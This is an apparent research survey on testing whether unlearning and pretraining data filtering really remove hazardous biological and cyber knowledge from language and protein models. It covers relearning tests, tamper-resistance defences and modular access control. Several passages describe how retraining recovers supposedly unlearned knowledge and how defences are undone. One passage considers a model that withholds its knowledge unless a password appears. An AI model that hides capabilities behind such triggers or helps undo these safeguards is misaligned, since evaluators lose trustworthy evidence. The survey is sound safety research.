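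Many owners had tried to clean their drives. Accounting Today's *Your Love Letters on EBay* reports that 36 percent of the drives were freshly formatted and still held old data. An operating system keeps a table of where each file sits on the disk. When a user deletes a file, the system usually changes its entry in the table and leaves the contents alone until it needs the space. Formatting does little more than erase the table. Garfinkel (2004) found that formatting a 10-gigabyte drive wrote to 21,541 of its approximately 20 million sectors, the small blocks in which a disk stores data, or 0.11 percent. To remove the files themselves, the owner has to overwrite the whole disk.

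A wiped disk and a formatted one both look empty to the person selling them. CSO's *Hard disk risk* (2003) gives this as a key reason so many organisations clean their disks badly. The students could tell the difference because they copied the data off each drive and examined it. Their paper, as quoted by InterPARES Trust, adds that a computer's own protections stop working once someone moves the drive to another machine. Similarly, a hosted model's filters don't protect a copy of its weights.

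### Why a low score proves little

Developers usually check unlearning by asking the model questions. The most common test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. Each question has four answers, so a model that guesses gets about 25 percent right. A model whose score falls from 60 percent to 26 percent after unlearning is doing little better than guessing, but it may still have the knowledge.

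But the model could also score 26 percent because it has learned to avoid the subject, because the treatment scrambles its internal activity whenever a question mentions viruses, or because it can no longer answer questions about anything. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers recovered supposedly unlearned information in several ways, including simply changing the format of the questions.

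Trying more prompts helps, but nobody can try them all, so failed attempts don't prove that a capability is gone. Looking inside the model doesn't prove it either. Linear probes, the simple detectors described earlier, find little of the missing knowledge in models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a model's internal activity. People have still extracted that knowledge with carefully written prompts.

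In a *relearning test*, the tester briefly retrains the treated model and checks whether the missing knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it for the first time. The first versions counted the training steps the model needed. Deeb and Roger point out that this count has no reliable baseline, since the tester would need to know how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would have taken. And if the retraining text contains the missing facts, the model may have learned them again from that text.

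### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger's solution is to test the model on facts that the retraining leaves out. Their test has five steps.

1. The tester collects facts that the original model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another. Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 and the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980, but neither date is any help with the other.
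2. The tester splits the facts at random into two sets, T and V. Deeb and Roger made T the larger, with 628 facts against 157 in V.
3. The developer applies the unlearning method to all the facts, in both sets.
4. The tester retrains the unlearned model on T alone.
5. The tester asks the model about V, then repeats the retraining and the questions with the original model for comparison.

Suppose the unlearned model now answers most of the questions about V correctly. The retraining text did not contain those answers, and nobody could work them out from T, so they must have come from the weights. The unlearning had hidden them without removing them. Deeb and Roger's explanation is that unlearning often gives a model a general tendency not to produce the facts, and that retraining on T reverses this tendency, which brings back the facts in V too.

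They also give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the model's weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. The method U has fully removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the two dates seemed equally likely beforehand, someone with full access to the unlearned weights could then do no better than toss a coin. Put another way, if the organisation had been founded in 1949, the unlearned weights would look no different, apart from the usual randomness of training.

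Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so the score on V serves as a proxy. A high score means that the weights still contain the answers, but a low score only suggests that they don't.

The *recovery rate* compares the two models after the same retraining:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V) ÷ (original model's accuracy on V)

Suppose the original model answers 80 percent of V correctly after retraining. Unlearning cuts the score to 30 percent, and retraining on T brings it back to 72 percent. The recovery rate is 72 ÷ 80, or 90 percent.

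The recovery rate counts correct guesses, so it overstates how much of the capability has returned, especially when the rate is low. A model without the capability would still get 25 percent of the questions right by chance, which gives a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 80, or 31 percent. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to correct for guessing gives (72 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25), or about 85 percent, close to the uncorrected 90 percent. But if retraining had raised the score only to 40 percent, the correction would lower the recovery rate from 50 percent to 27 percent.

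### What came back

Deeb and Roger ran the test on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training the model on wrong answers, and gradient difference, the simple method described earlier that uses a forget set and a retain set. The facts came from lists of twentieth-century events, the general exam MMLU, and a trimmed version of WMDP.

After unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for everything the model had learned in pretraining. Even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25 percent, the model still recovered most of the historical dates. Roger (2024) concluded in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that existing techniques were "much closer to refusal training than to information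 removal".

They also checked that the test could find knowledge they had hidden on purpose. They taught a model invented people's birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then trained only the second half to withhold some of the birthdays and still give the rest. The model's score on the withheld birthdays fell to 35 percent, against 82 percent on the others. Retraining quickly brought the score on the withheld birthdays back to 83 percent.

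Deeb and Roger found one exception to the general pattern when they tried to unlearn invented birthdays that they had taught the model by ordinary fine-tuning. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers came close to removing the birthdays. Their recovery rates were below 35 percent, and a model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2 percent at best after the same retraining. RMU again failed. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If so, experiments that teach a model made-up facts and then unlearn them will make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

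Deeb and Roger nearly missed that exception. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few of the invented names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about the duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the result for these two methods reversed. The test therefore depends heavily on the facts being independent.

### Damaged models and untouched ones

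By 2026 there were many more methods to test. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 of them on four models, looking at changes in the weights as well as at the answers. For each weight wᵢ that they examined, they estimated how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's prediction error E on a set of texts:

Fᵢ = average of (∂E/∂wᵢ)²

They then measured how far unlearning had shifted the whole list of F's, separately for the unwanted subject, for neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and for ordinary text. A precise method would shift the list a lot for the first and very little for the other two.

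None of the 12 methods came close to that on Llama 3.1 8B with WMDP. RMU, the most precise, shifted the unwanted subject by 7.05 percent and the neighbouring subjects by 6.04 percent. Four methods shifted the neighbouring subjects more than the unwanted one. Another four also disrupted the model's handling of ordinary text, and three barely changed the model.

Ataee and Triantafillou next gave 11 of the treated models a fixed amount of retraining. The five whose treatment had changed the target and left ordinary text mostly unchanged regained between 5.9 and 30.2 percentage points on WMDP. The model treated with RMU regained 27.4 points. Their other figures imply that the original model scored roughly 56 percent and that RMU had lowered its score by about 27 points, so retraining reversed nearly all of the loss.

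The remaining six models regained almost nothing. Three had little to regain because unlearning had hardly affected them, and the other three were too badly damaged for a little retraining to repair. A tester who looked only at how much they regained might wrongly rank these six as the most resistant. To avoid this mistake, a tester needs each model's score before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining, along with its score on a general exam at each stage.

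Testers can't use the size of the change in the weights in place of these scores. Across the 11 models, larger shifts on the unwanted subject tended to go with more recovery, and Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a shift doesn't show whether knowledge has gone. Testers also can't assume that a method will behave the same way on another model. RMU barely changed the larger Qwen3-32B, but on Zephyr-7B it affected the neighbouring subjects at least as much as the target.

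### Methods built to resist retraining

Researchers have responded by designing unlearning methods to withstand relearning. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to erase knowledge that ordinary unlearning leaves dormant. They hypothesize that once unlearning has switched off the part of a model that holds some knowledge, the training program can no longer locate that part to finish erasing it. MUDMAN therefore trains a copy of the model on the unwanted subject to reactivate the knowledge, then uses the copy to work out which changes would erase that knowledge.

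The method then discards any change that would harm the rest of the model. For each weight, let gᵤ be the gradient for unlearning and gᵣ the gradient for keeping everything else, where a gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment that training would make. The rule is

apply gᵤ if sign(gᵤ) = sign(gᵣ), otherwise apply 0

Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on three small models, the largest with about 1 billion weights. They made the models unlearn either Python programming or molecular biology, then retrained each one by a fixed amount and measured how much of the ability returned. In the biology experiments, they allowed MMLU scores to drop by at most one percentage point. An untreated model scored 43.5 percent on the biology part of WMDP after the same retraining. By their own figures, MUDMAN did 40 percent better than TAR, an earlier method built to survive retraining.

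This result is encouraging, but the comparison used a simplified TAR without its usual first stage, and much larger models may behave differently. Sondej and colleagues say the test with separate sets of facts could settle whether MUDMAN removes a capability or makes it harder to recover, but they did not run it.

Other methods try to slow retraining rather than erase anything further. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first tested how well earlier treatments held up. They applied nine of them to Llama 3.1 8B and counted the retraining steps each model needed to pass 60 percent on the biology part of WMDP. With the fastest training settings, all nine models needed between 20 and 66 steps. RMU's model took 23 and TAR's took 66. The untreated model, which started at 48 percent, took 10, while a model from another project, trained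 on filtered data, took 126.

The results also depended heavily on how hard the testers tried. With the gentlest settings, TAR's model had reached only 31 percent after 510 steps. A tester who stopped there would have called TAR a success. Deeb and Roger found that another protective method also failed when they tried a wider range of settings.

Rosati and colleagues then built a stronger defence, SpecDef. It rewrites some of the weights so that the model gives practically the same answers as before but becomes unstable when anyone retrains it. They applied it to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already undergone unlearning. With SpecDef at high strength, retraining broke the model under every setting in their main comparison, and its WMDP score stayed below 20 percent. SpecDef changed the model's scores on ordinary tests by about one point at most.

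SpecDef shows how a relearning test can go wrong. It is designed to leave the model's answers unchanged, so it cannot have removed any knowledge, but a model that breaks during retraining will fail to relearn even knowledge it still has. A tester can guard against this by also trying to teach the model something new and harmless. If the model can't learn that either, its failure to relearn biology isn't evidence of whether the weights still contain that knowledge.

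Rosati and colleagues prove that a sufficiently expert attacker can undo this class of defences by enlarging the model. The amount the attacker has to add grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength, so raising the strength from a thousand to a million roughly doubles it. Rosati and colleagues still think these defences are useful against accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to get round them.

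*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach called BECON. Training follows the slope of the model's error downhill. BECON flattens that slope for harmful material, so each retraining step achieves less. It also makes the error surface around the model much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows training further.

BECON was tested on Zephyr-7B after an unlearning method called NPO had reduced the model's score on the biology part of WMDP to about 26 percent. Three passes through the relearning material raised the score to 51 percent without BECON, but it stayed at 26 percent with BECON. Retraining on 60 examples raised the score to 63 percent without BECON and 36 percent with it.

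Those are modest amounts of retraining. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues spent much longer training protected versions of Llama 2 7B to give harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of replies to malicious prompts that an automatic checker judged harmful. RepNoise is another earlier method built to resist retraining.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
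|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON performed far better than the other two after 10 passes, but by 100 passes all three performed about the same. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. The experiment measured willingness to give harmful answers, which may return more easily than missing knowledge. Still, the loss of BECON's early lead is a good reason to ask for longer tests before accepting the flat result on Zephyr-7B as evidence of removal.

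### Did retraining reveal the knowledge or teach it?

Retraining always teaches a model something, so the knowledge it appears to recover may not have been there beforehand. Keeping the test facts (V) out of the retraining facts (T) rules out the simplest alternative, that the model learned the answers directly from the retraining data. But T might still contain hints about V, or practice with multiple-choice questions might make the model better at guessing.

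To find out, researchers can put a model that never had the knowledge through the same retraining. Deeb and Roger could do this with the invented birthdays because no model had already been trained on them. The 31.2 percent figure is the best accuracy they got from such a model. It is only about 6 points above guessing, so neither hints nor practice can explain much of the recovery in that experiment.

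The researchers had no comparison for the knowledge that Llama 3 acquired in pretraining. They relied instead on choosing facts that seemed unrelated, which is reasonable but leaves some doubt. A model pretrained without the dangerous material would provide that comparison.

Retraining on unrelated material gives further evidence. A small study posted on an online forum in 2026 retrained six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on data with no biology in it. The version treated with RMU rose from 28.1 percent to 69.5 percent on the biology part of WMDP, close to the original model's 73.2 percent. Its MMLU score fell by about 3 points during retraining, so the gain did not come from simply getting better at tests. The retraining data is also very unlikely to have taught it virology.

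A reader of Roger's essay raised a subtler objection, that the test could indicate hidden knowledge even after a perfect removal. If every fact about Harry Potter were cut out of a model, the gap might have such a distinctive shape that a little retraining on the subject would restore them all.

Roger replied that a gap like that would not be safe, because someone misusing the model might be able to reconstruct the facts from it. For instance, if a developer replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker who noticed could reverse the answers. The formal definition supports Roger, because if the gap reveals the missing facts, the mutual information is not zero and the removal was not complete.

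### When a recovered answer counts

A model can pick the right letter in a multiple-choice test without being able to explain the answer or help anyone use it. The forum study raised the scores of two unlearned models by switching off part of their internal activity, then examined what the models wrote for a sample of the questions where their answers had changed. Only 40 percent of the recovered answers in one model and 47 percent in the other had reasoning that supported them. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the answer, made no sense or had nothing to do with it.

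That is a serious warning about relying on scores, but it doesn't show that most of the recovery was false. The same check on questions that the models had answered correctly all along found sound reasoning behind only 63 and 60 percent of the answers. Much of the nonsense therefore came from damage that unlearning had already done. The recovered answers had sound reasoning between two-thirds and four-fifths as often as the ones the models had never lost. These figures are rough because the samples were small and one person judged the answers.

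General damage to a model can also make recovery look larger than it is. One of the six models, treated with gradient difference, gained 27.7 points on WMDP after the unrelated retraining, but its MMLU score also rose by 29.8 points, from the level of guessing. Retraining had restored the model's general abilities, including its knowledge of biology. This result still suggests that the knowledge was in the weights, but it can't show that the unlearning had affected biology in particular.

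Developers who report a recovery rate should add a sample of written answers, judged by someone who doesn't know which model produced them. For a dangerous subject, it is more useful to know whether the model can help with a task, and multiple-choice scores are only a rough guide to that.

### What a test can miss

A model can pass even a careful relearning test and still contain the knowledge it was supposed to unlearn. Deeb and Roger's test works because retraining the model on some of the facts undoes whatever is hiding the others. If an unlearning method hid each fact separately, in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss knowledge hidden this way, although it worked on the methods they tried.

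Roger describes a more worrying possibility, in which a developer makes a model withhold its knowledge unless the prompt contains a password, and no amount of retraining changes this. The knowledge would still be in the weights, but a relearning test would wrongly indicate that it was gone. Roger doubts that anyone can make a model that resistant to a well-equipped attacker. If someone did, relearning tests would become much less useful, since a failure to recover knowledge could mean either that it was missing or that the password lock had withstood the retraining.

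The test also suits facts better than skills. Deeb and Roger needed independent facts, so they kept only 785 of the 3,260 questions in the biology and cyber parts of WMDP. The questions they discarded included those that tested a skill. They say it would be hard to divide a capability such as programming into two sets so that learning one reveals nothing about the other. Roger thinks the test can be applied more widely, because writing Python depends on knowing its syntax and some standard patterns, which a tester could treat as facts. That would cover part of what a programmer knows, but to find out whether a model could still break into a computer, a tester would have to give it that task after retraining and compare it with a model that had never learned how.

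## Judging models that were never taught the dangerous material

A developer who filters dangerous material out of the training data doesn't have to find and erase the knowledge later. But the filter may miss some of the material, and the model may work out some of what was removed from related subjects. To measure what the filtering achieved, researchers need to train two otherwise identical models, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, and compare their performance on the dangerous subject and on other subjects.

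Each comparison requires training models from scratch, so public experiments are rare. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, said that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this work but are "incredibly secretive" about it (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered the training data for its 2025 open-weight model, particularly for hazardous biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the leading developers that mention such filtering gives precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore have to judge the method mainly from smaller experiments.

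### Filtering biology out of a language model

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the most thorough of these experiments on language models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, first on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each training document against a list of keywords, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the biology that WMDP covers. Any document that contains at least two of the keywords goes to a small classifier, which determines whether it is discarded. Looking up keywords takes very little computation, and the classifier processed fewer than a tenth of the documents, so filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing that went into training.

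The filtering relied on the classifier less than this design suggests. For the "strong" version, O'Brien and colleagues used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in the final stage. The "weak" version had the same main stage, but the classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, and the share removed fell to 4.96 percent. If the classifier was right, nearly half of what the strong filter removed from the final stage was harmless. To keep the comparison fair, O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining documents so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

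O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct the test, because someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part of WMDP. They made two harder versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. For the second, they kept 1,076 questions but never showed the model the choices together. They measured how probable the model considered each answer on its own and counted the most probable one as its choice.

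On the version of the test that didn't show the answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but slightly above a model treated with circuit breaking, a kind of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss on subjects outside biology, common-sense questions or reading comprehension.

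O'Brien and colleagues judged the filtered models still resistant after about 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. They estimated that this is more than ten times as much retraining as the best treatments for finished models can withstand. The result was clearer with ordinary encyclopedia articles. Retraining on these quickly undid circuit breaking, much as unrelated text had restored the biology scores of a model treated with RMU, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. One would expect this if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

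When O'Brien and colleagues altered the filtered models' internal activity to push them towards correct answers, the multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but the scores on the version without visible choices did not. They suspect that the intervention taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. To improve on filtering, they also added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, hoping to confuse the models further, but the filtered models' scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach true facts, so the scores must partly reflect familiarity with the style of the subject.

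The figure of 10,000 steps also depends on how the tester retrains the model and what counts as success. The filtered model that Rosati and colleagues retrained lasted only 126 steps, but they used different settings and the easier, unrepaired test, so the two numbers don't contradict each other. Neither number is a general measure of how much retraining a filtered model can withstand.

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. A tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up almost anywhere.

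### Filtering viruses out of a protein model

Biologists also use protein language models, which are trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn from millions of these chains by predicting amino acids hidden during training. Researchers use them to estimate how a protein folds or how a mutation will affect it. Developers usually release the weights, and someone could misuse the models to help design a dangerous virus.

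Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on ESM-2, a widely used protein language model design, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The UK AI Security Institute published the study in October 2026 with researchers from Oxford, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Broad Institute. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on the full collection of proteins and on filtered versions of it.

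Each filter removed everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest took out proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11 percent of the collection. The next added viruses that infect other animals, plants and fungi, and the one after that covered all viruses. The widest also removed proteins from other organisms that are closely related to viral proteins, for a total of 4.8 percent. For models with 3 billion weights, the team used only the two widest filters.

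The study used three tests. The basic one measured the model's average error in predicting hidden amino acids. In the second, the model ranked mutations by how badly they should affect a protein, and the researchers calculated how well its ranking correlated with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In the third, the model predicted whether two amino acids far apart in a chain touch when the protein folds.

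Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, and the loss grew with model size. On the mutation test, removing all viral proteins lowered the correlation by 0.068 at 650 million weights and by 0.124 at 3 billion, while smaller models showed no significant change. On the folding test, accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million weights and by 2.8 points at 3 billion. Prediction error on non-viral proteins hardly changed at any size, and the largest filtered models did slightly better on the folding test for these proteins.

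The losses grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071, or 36 percent as much. On non-viral mutations, the filtered model gained 99 percent as much as the unfiltered one. Larger filtered models therefore did better on viral mutations than smaller ones, but they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. That widening gap is the sense in which filtering "works better at scale", but a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger would care more about the filtered model's own score.

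In the largest model, about 77.5 percent of the extra prediction error came from one family of viruses, Retroviridae, which includes HIV. The losses on laboratory mutation data were similarly concentrated. The study had 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins. The correlation fell by an average of 0.342 on the six sets from Retroviridae, which account for slightly more than half of the total fall. Three sets from Flaviviridae, the family of dengue and Zika, account for almost another quarter, but three sets were too few for the researchers to be sure that filtering had caused any loss there. The correlation fell by about 0.04 on average across the other 22 sets, and by only 0.018 on Orthomyxoviridae, the family that includes influenza.

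Maiwald and colleagues suggest this is because their unfiltered models predicted retroviruses much better than any other family, so filtering could reduce performance most there. The small loss on influenza may mean only that the unfiltered model also predicted influenza poorly. A developer who reported only the average of 0.124 would suggest a moderate loss across all viruses, when the model had lost a great deal on one family and perhaps nothing on several others.

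The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the viral sequences they had held back. At every model size, 5,000 steps or fewer restored the average error and correlation to the level of the unfiltered model, and the computing cost less than $80 in the most expensive case. Results on some individual sets of measurements remained slightly worse than the unfiltered model's. The retrained models also became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral ones.

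"Recovery" is slightly misleading, because the filtered models had never seen these sequences and had to learn them. By the definitions used for other measures, filtering removed the capability and retraining rebuilt it. But retraining was quick. If the viral sequences were of average length, the unfiltered model was trained on about 15 billion tokens of them during pretraining, while 5,000 steps of retraining covered about 1.3 billion. A model that has learned how proteins work in general needs much less data to learn about viral proteins.

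### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

O'Brien and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues found much the same thing. In both studies, filtering caused a selective loss and did little harm elsewhere, and both teams conclude that developers need other safeguards as well. They describe their results differently, however. O'Brien and colleagues call the resistance of their filtered models "state-of-the-art", while Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "moderately effective" and "not durable". The UK AI Security Institute took part in both studies.

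The two papers differ in tone mainly because they judge filtering by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compare it with treatments for finished models, most of which fail within a few hundred fine-tuning steps, so 10,000 steps is a large improvement. Maiwald and colleagues consider what an attacker could afford, and by that standard both results look weak. They describe the language-model result as showing that it takes "up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps" to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues report 10,000 steps as the amount of retraining their models resisted.

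The protein study also used about four times as many tokens of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle. That may be true of weapons-related biology, where useful documents are scarce and choosing them takes expertise, but not of viral proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. The protein result is therefore a good guide only to subjects where the missing material is easy to find.

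Kyle O'Brien, who led the language-model study, seems to have reservations about the more optimistic view. When the study came out, O'Brien wrote on an online forum that simple filtering "seems like an effective technique for preventing unsafe knowledge", but that it had limitations and left open questions. In another post, O'Brien worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution and predicted that even aggressive filtering wouldn't hold up as models became more capable.

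A third group found weaknesses in a filtered model that was already in public use. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes tests of that safeguard. Scale AI, a company that took part in the research, reports that dangerous knowledge may persist inside the model and that common techniques can recover it. This evidence is harder to interpret than a comparison between two matched models. Nobody has released an Evo 2 trained on the full data, so it is difficult to tell how much the filter removed.

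### A small drop at Anthropic and a large one for token filtering

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried filtering on a wider set of subjects. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models without it. They reported that filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 percent relative to random guessing and preserved the models' useful abilities.

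A third-party summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reports that filtering lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points, from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent. If guessing scores 25 percent, the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. By this test, the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. The experiment therefore doesn't show that filtering can bring a knowledgeable model down to a safe level, though it does show that a developer can filter several subjects at once without much harm to general scores.

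Filtering whole documents can also discard useful text. A long article on infectious disease may contain a single dangerous paragraph, and the developer has to keep or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They labelled tokens using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into recognisable features, then trained small classifiers to imitate those labels. Token filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject as much as document filtering did, and harmed performance on other subjects less. Models trained this way could still learn to respond appropriately to questions about the missing subject.

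Rathi and Radford's models had up to 1.8 billion weights, and filtering worked better on the larger ones. For the largest, they estimate that a developer with the full data could reach the filtered model's level on the unwanted subject with 1/7,000 of the computing. The difference is so large partly because models improve most early in training, so a filtered model whose predictions are only moderately worse can still be at a level that an unfiltered one reached almost at once.

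Maiwald and colleagues found, as Rathi and Radford had, that the gap grows with model size. But in their protein models, the retraining needed to close it, measured as a share of pretraining, also grew with size, contrary to what Rathi and Radford had found. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens, because they learn more from each step. The larger models did learn faster, but they also had a larger gap to close.

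### Knowledge in a detachable module

Data filtering gives every user the same model. If a hospital laboratory needs advanced virology and the general public should not have it, the developer has to train two models, and more for each additional subject that only some customers should have. Gradient routing avoids this by reserving weights for a dangerous subject, which the developer can then keep or delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method into selective gradient masking.

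Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They worked at the research company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, and they call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which includes a large block of general-purpose weights. GRAM adds a small extra block, or module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the output of this part of a layer is

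E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

where h is the input, E₁ is the general block, E₂ to E₅ are the modules and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 2⁴, or 16, configurations from one training run.

The training program treats general and sensitive text differently. On general text, it updates the general weights in the usual way. In the experiments on realistic data, it also switched on a randomly chosen module for about one batch of general text in five, so that the model would work well with or without a module. On virology text, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The program always updates the module based on the error, but it updates the general weights only half the time.

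Roland and colleagues froze the general weights only part of the time while the model trained on sensitive text, so some virology could still enter them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes these weights simply as frozen, which overstates the separation. The fraction of time they stay frozen is adjustable. Freezing them more often isolates the subject better, but the model then learns it less well.

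Roland and colleagues scored their models with a *compute ratio*, which converts prediction error into training time:

compute ratio = (training the ordinary model needed to reach this error) ÷ (its full training)

The ordinary model has no modules and trains on all the data. A ratio of 1 means a model predicts text on a subject as well as the fully trained ordinary model does. A ratio of 0.6 means it predicts as well as the ordinary model did 60 percent of the way through training.

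The first experiment used 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. With a topic's module switched on, the model's average ratio on that topic was 0.95, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. Switching off the module for stories about deadlines lowered the ratio to 0.61, slightly below the 0.65 for a filtered model. These losses are modest because most of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline is ordinary English, which it learns from the other stories. The method still worked in a further experiment with 20 separate topics.

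The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights. Roland and colleagues trained them on 16 billion tokens of web pages, general scientific papers and computer code, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed one. The model was as good at virology with all four modules switched on as with the virology module alone.

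The deleted subjects were also about as hard to restore by retraining as filtered ones, whereas an unlearning method lost most of its effect. But the retraining used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say this represents a limited attacker and that more retraining should restore some of the capability, as it would in a filtered model. The result supports the claim that GRAM resembles filtering, but it is weak evidence of how either would hold up against a determined attacker.

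GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. Filtering treated every unlabelled document as harmless, so the filtered model learned the sensitive subjects from those documents and reached an average ratio of 0.85 on them. GRAM kept all its modules on for unlabelled text and scored only 0.60 after the researchers deleted the relevant modules. The researchers think the modules absorbed most of the unlabelled sensitive text, as developers hope will happen with gradient routing. This could be valuable, because a real filter always misses something. However, the researchers removed the labels at random, and real filters tend to miss particular kinds of documents, such as those in unusual languages or with unfamiliar terms. Roland and colleagues say they have not yet studied errors of that kind.

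Finally, they trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. At each size, they compared a GRAM model that kept only its virology module with a model trained only on general and virology text. The two performed similarly throughout, and both fell further behind the ordinary model on the missing subjects as size increased. The researchers ran the two largest sizes only once each, and at 5 billion weights the GRAM model was unexpectedly good at virology, which they attributed to poorly chosen settings. They also warn that the widening gap is relative, as in the protein study. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at the missing subjects than smaller ones.

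This research is still early. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, so nobody knows whether a model without its cybersecurity module would fail at breaking into a computer. Nobody knows, either, how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which could erode it if, for instance, the sample conversations touched on the missing subjects.

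### When dangerous and useful knowledge overlap

Filtering and detachable modules both face a more basic objection, which is that dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with useful knowledge to separate. A filter narrow enough to spare vaccine research may leave in enough biology for a capable model to work out the dangerous material, and one broad enough to prevent that may make the model useless for medicine. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible for some capabilities by any method, and Anthropic calls this a deeper open problem.

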